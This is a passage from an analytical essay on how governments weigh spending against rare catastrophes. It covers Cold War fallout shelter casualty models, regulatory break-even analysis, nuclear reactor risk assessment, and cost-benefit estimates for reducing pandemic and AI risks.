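The programme now works in other parts of the world on biological threats, border security, nuclear and chemical security, and the transport and elimination of weapons. Its budget is shrinking, from $351 million in fiscal year 2024, according to OpenOMB's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* (2024), to $282.8 million in 2026. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* requests $221.3 million for 2027, a further cut of 22%, and explains the cut as a way to match new defence priorities and have allies carry more of the burden. Its entry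 for the programme lists activities but no measure of results, and rates of evaluation are low elsewhere in defence too. The department's whole security cooperation budget, which includes Nunn-Lugar, was $5.2 billion in 2026. About $9 million of that, less than 0.2%, was for monitoring and evaluation, though the department has asked for $16 million in 2027.

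## Cold War fallout shelters: modelled survivors and disputed assumptions

Officials who wanted money for fallout shelters eventually had an estimate of how many lives their programme would save, which the managers of Nunn-Lugar did not have for theirs. The estimate came from attack models that compared the deaths in a hypothetical nuclear war with and without shelters.

Shelters are one part of civil defence, which also includes warning people of an attack and evacuating them. When a nuclear weapon explodes near the ground, the fireball vaporises soil, which rises with the cloud and comes down as radioactive dust, or fallout, often far from the explosion. A fallout shelter protects people from radiation from fallout but does little against the blast.

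### How analysts estimated lives saved

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, reviewed these calculations in 1979. As OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) describes them, the analysts worked roughly as follows:

1. They assumed an attack, including the number of weapons, their power, their targets and the height at which they would explode.
2. They mapped the blast damage around each explosion and used typical winds to map where the fallout would land.
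3. They laid these maps over a map of the population, which some models divided into squares about 4,000 yards wide.
4. They assumed how many people in each area would be in each kind of shelter.
5. They worked out each group's radiation dose and added up the likely survivors.

The fourth step relies on the protection factor, which is the dose outside a shelter divided by the dose inside:

$$\text{dose inside} = \frac{\text{dose outside}}{\text{protection factor}}$$

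Suppose the fallout in a town would give a person outdoors a total dose of 4,000 rem, several times a lethal dose. A shelter with a protection factor of 40 would reduce that to 100 rem, which can make people ill but seldom kills them. An ordinary basement with a factor of 10 would reduce it to 400 rem, which would kill roughly half of those exposed without good medical care.

Suppose the town has 100,000 people. If 60,000 stay in houses with a protection factor of 3, they receive about 1,300 rem each and die. Another 30,000 go to basements, where half of them die, and the remaining 10,000 reach proper shelters and live. The model gives 75,000 deaths. If everyone reaches a proper shelter instead, almost no one dies, so the programme saves about 75,000 lives by the model's estimate.

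Whether the shelters save lives depends on how much fallout lands on the town. If we take 450 rem as the fatal dose, people in the houses die when the outdoor dose exceeds 1,350 rem, and people in the shelters die when it exceeds 18,000 rem. The shelters therefore save lives only when the outdoor dose is between those two levels.

The estimates OTA collected therefore depended heavily on their assumptions. For a Soviet attack on American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, they ranged from 22 million deaths, if people had only the protection of everyday life, to 2 million, if everyone reached a shelter with a protection factor of at least 25. The estimate was 14 million if people used the existing shelters near their homes. Seasonal changes in the typical winds could also alter casualties by a factor of about three.

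### Thick walls and working shelters

Twelve inches of concrete or 18 inches of earth cut the penetrating gamma radiation from fallout to a tenth. In an Oak Ridge National Laboratory test, American families given tools and instructions built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours. These results are good evidence that a shelter would block radiation, but much weaker evidence that warnings, shelters, supplies and people would work together well enough in a war to keep the population alive.

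According to OTA, "no one at all" thought American civil defence was effective, although it looked effective on paper. The country had more identified shelter spaces than people, and its drivers emptied the cities every holiday weekend. But the survival supplies the government had bought for shelters in the early 1960s had expired, and officials planned to restock during a crisis. Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge (1978), in *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs*, reported that protecting people near their homes would require food and water for 120 million shelter spaces and more than 500,000 trained shelter managers. They thought these preparations would take at least a year of intensive effort.

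A shelter without water can lose most of its value even if its walls are sound. Suppose someone behind a protection factor of 40 has to go outside for an hour a day to find water. If the radiation is spread evenly over time, that person receives about 260 rem instead of 100, and the effective protection factor falls to 15. Experts also disagreed about how long people would have to stay inside. In early 1962, Time magazine reported that the government assumed two weeks or less, while many scientists thought one to three months more realistic.

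Warning time matters even more for evacuation. A declassified American memo, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that the Soviet Union could keep its deaths below 20 million if it had three days to empty its cities, and below 10 million if it had seven. But an attack that caught people on the roads might kill more of them than if they had stayed at home. The United States had never attempted an evacuation on this scale. Social scientists whom Sullivan and his colleagues consulted expected the public to cooperate overwhelmingly, partly because people do so in natural disasters. That evidence is relevant, but people fleeing a hurricane usually know where it is heading and expect help from the rest of the country.

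### Asking Congress for shelters

In March 1951, during the Korean War, the new Federal Civil Defense Administration asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to find, improve and build shelters. According to *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985), a history published by the federal emergency agency, the Administration's officials could not say exactly what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it might save. One explained that the job was massive and the sum seemed a good start. Congress approved $31.75 million for the whole programme.

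The missing estimate was only one reason for the cut. The front in Korea had begun to stabilise, and leading members of the appropriations committees thought civil defence was mainly a job for states and cities. The agency's director had also said that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, which made smaller sums look pointless. Even so, the officials did little to improve their case. They asked for the same $250 million in each of the next two years, and Congress again granted only a small fraction of it.

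In 1957 a panel of experts known as the Gaither committee proposed to President Eisenhower that the government spend $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters, which it estimated would "save nearly half the casualties" in a nuclear war. It reported that it could find no other defence likely to save more lives for the same money. Congress had given civil defence about $65 million a year in Eisenhower's first term, so the proposal amounted to nearly 400 years of spending at that rate. Eisenhower refused because he wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union.

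The panel's view of the threat later lost credibility. At a 1976 U.S. congressional hearing, one speaker said the panel's report had "invented the first missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. This is a reason to distrust the panel's evidence about the threat, but it doesn't show that the shelters would have failed.

President Kennedy argued differently in May 1961. He conceded that civil defence could not promise protection from blast and would not deter an attack, but pointed out that a war might start through accident or miscalculation. He called shelters "insurance which we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing" against that possibility. He asked for $207.6 million, which paid for finding, marking and stocking existing shelter space. Congress approved the full amount, partly because of the confrontation over Berlin that summer. It had not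 fully funded a civil defence request since the Second World War.

The support did not last. The next year Kennedy requested $695 million, and Congress provided only about half as much as it had the year before. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the head of civil defence, Stewart Pittman, answered the critics point by point and won over a sceptical House subcommittee. The House then passed a bill to subsidise new shelters. A month later a different subcommittee, which controlled the money, cut the year's request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million. Its chairman, Albert Thomas, said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." Under President Johnson the yearly appropriation fell from $105.2 million to $60.5 million.

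It is hard to find a consistent standard of evidence in this history. Congress faulted officials in 1951 for having no estimate of lives saved, Eisenhower turned down a proposal that included one, and Kennedy received all the money he requested after justifying it with an analogy. Evidence did persuade some members of Congress in 1963, but not those who controlled the budget.

Kennedy's insurance analogy also leaves out the hardest questions. The CIA's copy of the *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, from a 1978 interagency review, notes that a decision about insurance depends on how bad the damage could be, how likely it is and what the cover costs. Officials had used the insurance argument to justify both Kennedy's programme, worth $550 million in 1979 prices, and a later one under President Nixon, worth $115 million. Because the argument fits both budgets, a government can't use it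 to choose between them. The argument also assumes that shelters would work in an attack, but there is no guarantee of that comparable to an insurer's legal duty to pay after a fire.

### The studies of 1978 and 1979

In the 1970s American officials became worried about the Soviet Union's much larger civil defence programme, which included plans to empty its cities before a war. Several agencies estimated what such plans could achieve. Sullivan and his colleagues studied the American population for the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, which then ran civil defence. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) and a study by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) covered the Soviet population, and OTA summarised both.

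| Study | Population | Cities not evacuated | Cities evacuated | Enemy also attacks evacuees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues, March 1978 | American | 60–80% die | About 10% die | 20–30% die |
| CIA, July 1978 | Soviet | Well over 100 million killed or injured | Low tens of millions killed or injured, after a week's preparation | – |
| ACDA, December 1978 | Soviet | – | 25–35 million die | About 50 million die, or 70–85 million in a heavier attack |

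Sullivan and his colleagues found that 60% to 80% of Americans would die in a large attack even if existing shelters were put to the best use. Evacuation did about as well as a national system of strong blast shelters and was far cheaper. The interagency review put the cost of a crash programme of blast and fallout shelters at $65 billion over five years, and that of better evacuation planning and some protection for government leaders at $1.6 billion. But Sullivan's result assumed at least a week of warning, and the agency that commissioned the study would have run the larger programme.

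The CIA's and ACDA's estimates differ by more than the table suggests, because the CIA's figure for an evacuation includes the injured and ACDA's counts only the dead. They differ partly because ACDA assumed that between a third and two thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout. Boeing, the aircraft and missile maker, estimated that an American attack would kill 27% of the Soviet population if city dwellers walked away from the cities for a day, but only 4% if they also dug simple shelters. Digging would be difficult in frozen or muddy ground.

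OTA also compared official estimates of deaths from an all-out attack on the United States. Without civil defence, they ranged from 105 million (ACDA's lowest) to 165 million (the Defense Department's highest). With the cities evacuated, the civil defence agency expected about 20 million deaths and the Defense Department 40 to 55 million, while ACDA's percentages work out at roughly 70 to 90 million. The agencies broadly agreed about how deadly an attack would be without civil defence, where the highest estimate was about 1.6 times the lowest, but disagreed much more about how much evacuation would help, with the highest estimate more than four times the lowest.

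Even the reason for the disagreement was unclear. OTA's main text attributes the gap between the civil defence agency's and the Defense Department's estimates mostly to different assumptions about protection from fallout, but its appendix says that both assumed good protection and differed over how many weapons would explode on the ground. OTA did not try to determine whether a large programme would make a big difference or what kind would be worth its cost.

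Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the White House staff, recommended the evacuation programme in *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, a memo to President Carter's national security adviser. He wrote that it would raise spending over five years from $700 million to $1,625 million and add about 55 million survivors in a major war. The extra spending comes to about $17 per additional survivor if the war happens, or $1,700 per expected additional survivor if the chance of war is 1 in 100.

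The 55 million is a rough estimate. Huntington subtracted the midpoint of one range (35% to 65% of Americans surviving under the existing programme) from the midpoint of another (60% to 90% with the new one). The ranges reflected different assumptions about the war, and ACDA had insisted on the low end of the second. There is no reason to treat the midpoints as the most likely outcomes.

ACDA also objected that the estimates left out what would happen after the first 30 days. Huntington answered that any judgement about that period would be "90 percent conjecture". That uncertainty is a fair reason not to print a precise figure, but a count that stops at 30 days includes everyone still alive at that point as saved. People who survived the fallout could still starve if farms, factories and transport did not recover before stocks ran out. OTA concluded that the effects nobody could calculate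 were at least as important as those analysts had tried to calculate.

Huntington had a better answer to the claim that survivors would envy the dead, which was that the survivors should decide that for themselves.

### If the enemy aims at the survivors

Critics of shelters argued that an enemy could change its attack by using more weapons, exploding them lower to crush blast shelters, or aiming at the places where evacuees had gone.

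Retargeting, however, would reduce the damage to other targets. A weapon exploded low enough to destroy strong shelters flattens ordinary buildings over a smaller area than a higher burst would, and a weapon aimed at refugees in the countryside cannot be used against a factory or an airfield. An enemy trying to win a war would have little military reason to retarget, though one trying to kill as many people as possible might.

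The interagency review estimated that evacuating cities in the United States would increase survival whether or not an attack was aimed at the population. If people stayed in the cities, 35% to 65% would survive an attack that was not aimed at them, and 25% to 40% would survive one that was. If they evacuated, the estimates rose to 60% to 90% and 50% to 70%, respectively.

But the gain shrinks if the enemy responds to the evacuation by targeting people. At the midpoints, survival then rises from 50% to 60% instead of 75%. That is still more than 20 million additional survivors, but well under half of the benefit Huntington claimed.

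### If shelters make war more likely

A more troubling objection was that civil defence could help cause a war. Leaders who believed that most of their people would survive might take greater risks. An enemy that saw cities being evacuated might conclude that an attack was coming and strike first.

Supporters answered that civil defence would strengthen deterrence, since a government that could protect its people would be harder to blackmail. Others thought it would make no difference, because no sensible leader would risk nuclear war because of an uncertain estimate of how many people would survive. They assumed that civil defence had not influenced leaders in past crises. There had been only a few crises, so even an accurate record would be weak evidence about the next one.

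Evacuation plans that cut the share of people killed in a war from 50% to 25% would reduce expected deaths unless they at least doubled the chance of war. If the enemy retargeted and the share killed fell only to 40%, a rise of a quarter in the chance of war, such as from 1% to 1.25% a year, would cancel the benefit. A rise that small would be impossible to detect, so neither side of the debate could have proved its case from experience.

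The objection is stronger against evacuation than against shelters built in peacetime. Shelters don't change in a crisis, whereas moving tens of millions of people within a few days looks like preparation for war. But evacuation was cheaper. The objection is weakest for countries without nuclear weapons, which could not start a nuclear war. Norway is one such country, and its government proposed in January 2025 to require shelters in large new buildings again.

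President Reagan's request for $252 million for fiscal year 1983, the first instalment of a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan, met both kinds of doubt. Opponents called it part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. Congress approved $147.8 million. The House Appropriations Committee said it still thought more civil defence was important, but did not believe the evacuation plan would work.

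## Regulation of uncertain disasters: cost-benefit and break-even analysis

Congress never settled on what evidence it wanted for fallout shelters, but since 1981 presidents have instructed federal agencies in writing to weigh a major rule's benefits against its costs before issuing it. Agencies can take most of the numbers for common hazards, such as car crashes, from records, but for rare disasters they have to assume some of the numbers or calculate what values would make the benefits at least equal the costs.

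### What regulators must show

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires a full analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a single year. According to the *Regulatory Impact Analysis Frequently Asked Questions*, either benefits or costs can meet that threshold, so a rule that costs little may still need a full analysis if it is meant to prevent an expensive disaster.

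Circular A-4 is the budget office's manual for these analyses. The agency explains what problem the rule would solve and what would happen without it, compares alternatives, and puts a money value on costs and benefits where it can. It converts future sums to present values at discount rates of 3% and 7% a year. If the rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency must also show how likely the possible results are. Agencies should use the best studies available, but the circular doesn't require a trial.

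An agency that can't quantify a benefit still has to describe it and, if the benefit is likely to be important, carry out a break-even analysis, which calculates how small the benefit could be "before the rule would yield zero net benefits". Security rules were an obvious candidate for this kind of analysis. In early 2003, OMB asked the public how agencies could analyse homeland security rules better, in its *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003).

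The circular in force in late 2026 is the original September 2003 version. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with a version that, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, had a default discount rate of 2%, recommended a global point of view, and kept the draft's recommendations for weighting benefits and costs by who receives or pays them. In January 2025 the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, and Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms that this happened. Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office, thought that the old 7% rate was too high but that a default of about 3% would be easier to defend than the draft's 1.7%.

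Preventing $1 million of damage 50 years from now is worth about $34,000 today at a 7% discount rate and about $372,000 at 2%. Under the 2003 version, agencies are also supposed to focus on benefits to American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the main total for a worldwide disaster would leave out most of the deaths. NASA's asteroid studies counted those deaths.

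The current administration has kept the 1993 order but weakened it in practice, according to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026). Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one, and the repeals must save more than the new rule costs, a test that ignores benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency set weaker limits on gas turbine emissions than it might have, and declined to put a money value on the health effects on the grounds that the estimates were too uncertain. Uncertainty is a poor reason, because the agency could have calculated how many extra deaths would cancel the savings to businesses and let readers judge whether that many were likely. The 1993 requirement was still in place in November 2026, when two researchers argued that tax rules should be exempt from it, according to *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White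 House Mandates* (Speck, 2026).

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) points out that Circular A-4 also covers only formal rules. A decision to fund a telescope, a drug stockpile or an AI safety institute doesn't have to pass this test. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory analysis that tried to calculate the value of preventing a bioterrorist attack or mitigating a pandemic. He proposed adding guidance on catastrophic risks to the circular, which would require agencies to give numbers and a written justification that did not depend on the numbers alone.

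### Expected loss and the price of a small risk

If a rule makes disasters less likely without changing how bad they are, its yearly benefit is

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - p_i')\,L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the yearly probability of outcome $i$ without the rule, $p_i'$ is the probability with it, and $L_i$ is the loss in money. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 200 people and destroy $600 million of property. If each death counts as a loss of $12 million, the explosion would cost $3 billion, and the expected loss is $3 million a year. A rule that removes 20% of the risk is worth $600,000 a year, so it passes if it costs the plant less than that.

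The $12 million is a value of a statistical life, which American agencies estimate mainly by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. If workers give up $1,180 a year to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them together give up $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Wages are reasonable evidence of what people will pay to avoid small, familiar risks. They are much weaker evidence for a risk of 1 in 100, because people may not have the money to pay 100 times as much.

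### Solving for the missing number

For a terrorist attack, an agency may have a fair idea of the rule's cost and the damage an attack would do, but no good estimate of how often attacks would happen. It can then calculate how often they would have to happen for the rule to pay:

$$\text{required yearly event rate} = \frac{\text{yearly cost}}{\text{loss per event} \times \text{fraction of risk removed}}$$

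Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and reduces the risk of a $10 billion attack by 10%. The rule breaks even if there would otherwise be one attack every ten years on average. It would then prevent one attack a century, saving $10 billion for $10 billion of spending. This rate counts attacks that would succeed without the rule but with every other precaution in place, so nobody can read it directly from the historical record.

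The answer changes a great deal with the other two inputs. This is how often attacks must happen for the same $100 million rule to break even:

| Loss per attack | Rule removes 1% of risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 a year | 1 a year | 1 in 5 years |
| $10 billion | 1 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 50 years |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 500 years |

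Break-even analysis is useful when an official can tell whether the true rate of attacks is above or below the break-even rate. If a rule breaks even with one attack in 500 years, most people will accept it without knowing the true rate, and few would accept one that needs ten attacks a year. Between these extremes, the calculation only shows what people disagree about. It also provides no evidence that a rule works, because the analyst has to assume the fraction of risk it removes.

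### Passports at the land border

Since June 2009, travellers entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico have needed a passport or another secure document. Before then, Americans could often cross by stating their citizenship. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), of the RAND Corporation, analysed this Homeland Security rule in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. They used a commercial model built for insurers to estimate the expected loss from terrorism, then calculated what fraction of that risk the rule would have to remove for its benefits to equal its costs.

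Using the insurers' model, Willis and LaTourrette estimated an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. The rule would break even if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%, which implies a cost of about $350 million a year. If the true risk was half as large, the required reduction would be 14% to 26%, and if it was twice as large, about 3.5% to 6.6%.

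An expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year is equivalent to one $100 billion attack every 19 to 37 years, a rate that is hard to confirm or refute from a few decades of history. Checking documents at land borders also may not be able to remove even 7% of all terrorism risk. The best-known terrorist to arrive from Canada, Ahmed Ressam, came by ferry in December 1999 with explosives in the boot of a rented car. He already had a Canadian passport in a false name, and customs officers caught him because he seemed nervous. The rule may still have been worth having for reasons this calculation left out, such as reducing ordinary document fraud.

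### Mueller and Stewart against security spending

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the same method to all American homeland security spending in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated that the country was spending $75 billion a year more than before the September 11 attacks, and assumed that this extra spending reduced the risk by 45%. They thought the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 would have done about $100 million of damage. The extra spending would break even only if, without it, there would be 1,667 attacks of that size a year, or more than four a day.

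That figure is high partly because they chose a small attack. They put the loss from the September 2001 attacks at about $200 billion, and for attacks of that size the formula requires about five every six years, which is still far more than anyone has observed.

Stewart and Mueller argued against airport body scanners, which would cost $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that the scanners would remove 5% to 10% of the risk of a bombing that would cost $2 billion to $50 billion. The scanners would justify their cost only if, without them, more than one attack from American airports would succeed every two years. Some security measures fare better under this method. In an earlier study, Stewart and Mueller estimated that strengthened cockpit doors cost $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for air marshals.

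Defenders of the spending can fairly object that the observed rate of attacks is low because security works, but this objection has limits. Mueller collected about fifty known plots against the United States in the decade after 2001, many of them by amateurs. If there would have been 1,667 attacks a year without the extra spending, that spending must have deterred more than 300 attacks for each plot that came to light.

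Another reply is that the loss estimates are too low, because the United States responded to the 2001 attacks with wars that cost trillions of dollars. If a similar attack cost $2 trillion in total, the required rate would fall to one every twelve years. However, a government that counts the cost of its own reaction should also consider reacting less.

Critics can also dispute the assumption that scanners reduce the risk by 5% to 10%. If scanners halved the risk, one attack about every eleven years would be enough to justify their cost, assuming losses in the middle of the range. But the little test evidence available makes a reduction that large hard to believe. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons and bombs past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Scanners may still deter people who don't know how often they fail.

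### Estimating the rate for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators try to estimate the accident rate itself. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind Rasmussen's 1975 study, begins with events that could start an accident, such as losing power from the grid. Analysts draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to individual parts. If a plant has two pumps and needs only one, the system fails when both pumps fail, so the analysts multiply the pumps' failure probabilities and adjust for causes that could disable both. A single pump fails if its motor, valve or power supply fails, so they add the probabilities of those failures, as long as they are small.

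Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, all its backup generators fail in one of 500 such cases, and operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. This sequence would damage the reactor core once in 150,000 years. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core gives the core damage frequency. Plants test and start their pumps and generators thousands of times, so the failure rates of parts are fairly well known. The estimates for human error and for extreme floods and earthquakes are much weaker.

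The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. In practice, the commission also uses a benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. When it studied five plants in 1990, it estimated that the frequency of core damage from accidents starting inside the plant ranged from about 4 in a million to 3 in 10,000 a year.

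The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five reactors have had core meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), not counting smaller partial melts. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. The three at Fukushima had the same cause, so counting three accidents is fairer, which gives a rate of about one per 7,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least three accidents by now would be about 32%. At Rasmussen's median of 1 in 20,000, it would be about 8%. The lowest estimates therefore seem too optimistic for the world as a whole, but the record isn't enough to determine the rate for American plants, which differ from Chernobyl and have had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years.

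Fukushima also shows that the method is weakest when one event can disable many backups at once. In 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, whose owner had planned for less than 6 metres, and the water disabled nearly all the backup generators. Even good data on how often a generator fails to start could not have predicted that.

American regulators then had to decide whether to require filters on the emergency vents of similar reactors, to catch radioactive material during an accident. The commission's staff recommended the filters in 2012. The quantified benefits did not cover the cost, but the staff thought that benefits they could not quantify justified it. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015. Even in the industry with the best risk estimates, the decision depended on how much weight regulators gave to what the estimates left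 out.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and extreme risks

Some researchers want governments to apply the same arithmetic to disasters that could kill most of humanity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more American spending on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. Their calculation goes as follows:

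1. They take risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
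3. They assume that a package of measures would lower the chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
4. With 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes.

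Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, a benefit worth $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of these inputs are cautious, but the result depends on the third step. The risk estimates in the first step do not enter the final sum. They only make a cut of 0.1 points believable, since it would be about 5% of a 1.85% risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half of it for the same cut. To support the 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the ways the world might be, given what we know, but this only explains what the number means and is not evidence for it.

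The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of healthy life. If officials used $100,000, which is closer to the standards used for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test under the cautious assumptions.

Very little of the package is for AI safety, either. Of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, about $299 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A package can pass even if parts of it would fail, so the overall result is weak evidence about any single part. On the same cautious values, the AI spending alone would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade, which is about one seven-hundredth of the AI risk on Ord's estimate. If the risk were 100 times smaller, the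 spending would have to remove about 15% of it. The required reduction is small if Ord is roughly right, but the case for the spending still needs a reason to think it would achieve that reduction.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley make an argument that doesn't rely on unprecedented events. One estimate put the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a yearly risk of about 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion that the biological measures would cost. The evidence about this hazard is much better than the evidence about unprecedented ones, but the measures would have to remove about 19% of the risk to break even on these benefits alone, which leaves little room for error about their efficacy. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of one fifth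 is easily achievable.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with a similar calculation. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

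A formal model replaces this rough sum with a choice between consuming income now and spending it to improve the chance of survival. In simplified form, people should keep spending until

$$-\delta'(x) \times V = 1$$

where $x$ is spending per person, $\delta(x)$ is the risk of death that remains, and $V$ is the value of a life. The left side is the value of the risk that the last dollar removes. At $10 million per life, the last dollar spent on each person must lower that person's risk by at least 1 in 10 million. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations.

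Evidence from wages gives some support for the value of $V$, although a 1% risk is about 100 times the size of the risks that researchers usually price. The 1% figure comes from expert opinion about AI. The function $\delta(x)$, which describes how much risk each extra dollar removes, matters just as much and has the least evidence behind it. Spending 5% of GDP for 20 years adds up to one year's GDP, which is roughly what eliminating the whole 1% risk would be worth. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, it would justify spending about 0.5% of GDP a year. By the same rough calculation, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified only if it removes about a fifth of the risk. Jones acknowledges that the answer depends on effectiveness. Most scenarios support spending 1%, but how persuasive that is depends on the range of effectiveness they cover.

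The Covid comparison has the same gap. By 2020 officials could count deaths and had reason to think that keeping people apart would slow a virus that spreads between them. For AI, an official would need separate evidence that more spending would lower the risk. One per cent of American GDP is also more than $300 billion a year, far above the $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley's package.

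Another economic model reaches an even higher figure by assuming that the spending works completely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares a future with risky AI to one in which people give up a fraction of their consumption every year and a good outcome is certain. Even with a risk of around 1%, in line with estimates by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic of AI doom, the model implies that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, the 10% figure is the value of guaranteed safety, which no one can currently offer.

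## Fat tails, deep uncertainty and the precautionary principle

Economists need a probability to calculate how much it's worth spending to prevent an AI disaster or an engineered pandemic. For events that have never happened, they take it from expert opinion. Some economists think such numbers are worse than useless. Others reply that officials can't avoid using them, because every decision implies a probability, even if nobody states it.

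### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, because it knows how often a roulette wheel will stop on red. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction, and his 1937 examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. On such questions, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". This state is now called deep uncertainty, and some hold that nobody can justify a numerical probability under it.

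The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think catastrophes in general belong in this category. Phillips-Robins quotes their view that putting probabilities on pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" is "to mislead ourselves and others", and that we can talk about them "only in terms of stories". They have a point about misleading people, because a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic looks just like a 3% failure rate for a pump, even though only the pump's rate comes from thousands of trials.

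If Kay and King are right, a government can act on a convincing story without trials. But it will struggle to decide how much to spend, because a good story about a pandemic supports a $1 billion programme about as well as a $100 billion one.

### Does every decision imply a probability?

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People may refuse to put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, so they behave as if the chance were tiny.

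The Dutch book argument goes further, holding that the prices a person accepts for bets must add up the way probabilities do if they are to avoid a certain loss. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a pandemic this decade, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so this person has spent $1.20 to win $1. A sensible person can decline to bet, but Phillips-Robins argues that officials can't, because doing nothing is also a choice and society suffers if it turns out badly. He concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking.

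He is right that officials can't avoid choosing, but their choices reveal less than his argument needs. A government that spends $100 million on a measure against a $1 trillion catastrophe acts as if the measure lowers the probability by at least 1 in 10,000. If it refuses, it acts as if the reduction is smaller. This is a break-even calculation worked back from the decision, so it can't show how much the measure actually lowers the probability. The betting argument requires only that an official's probabilities be consistent with each other. An official who puts the chance of a pandemic at 1% and the chance of no pandemic at 99% meets that requirement, and so does one who says 90% and 10%.

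Some choices don't imply consistent probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If their bets revealed probabilities, they would have to believe that red and black each had less than an even chance in the second urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

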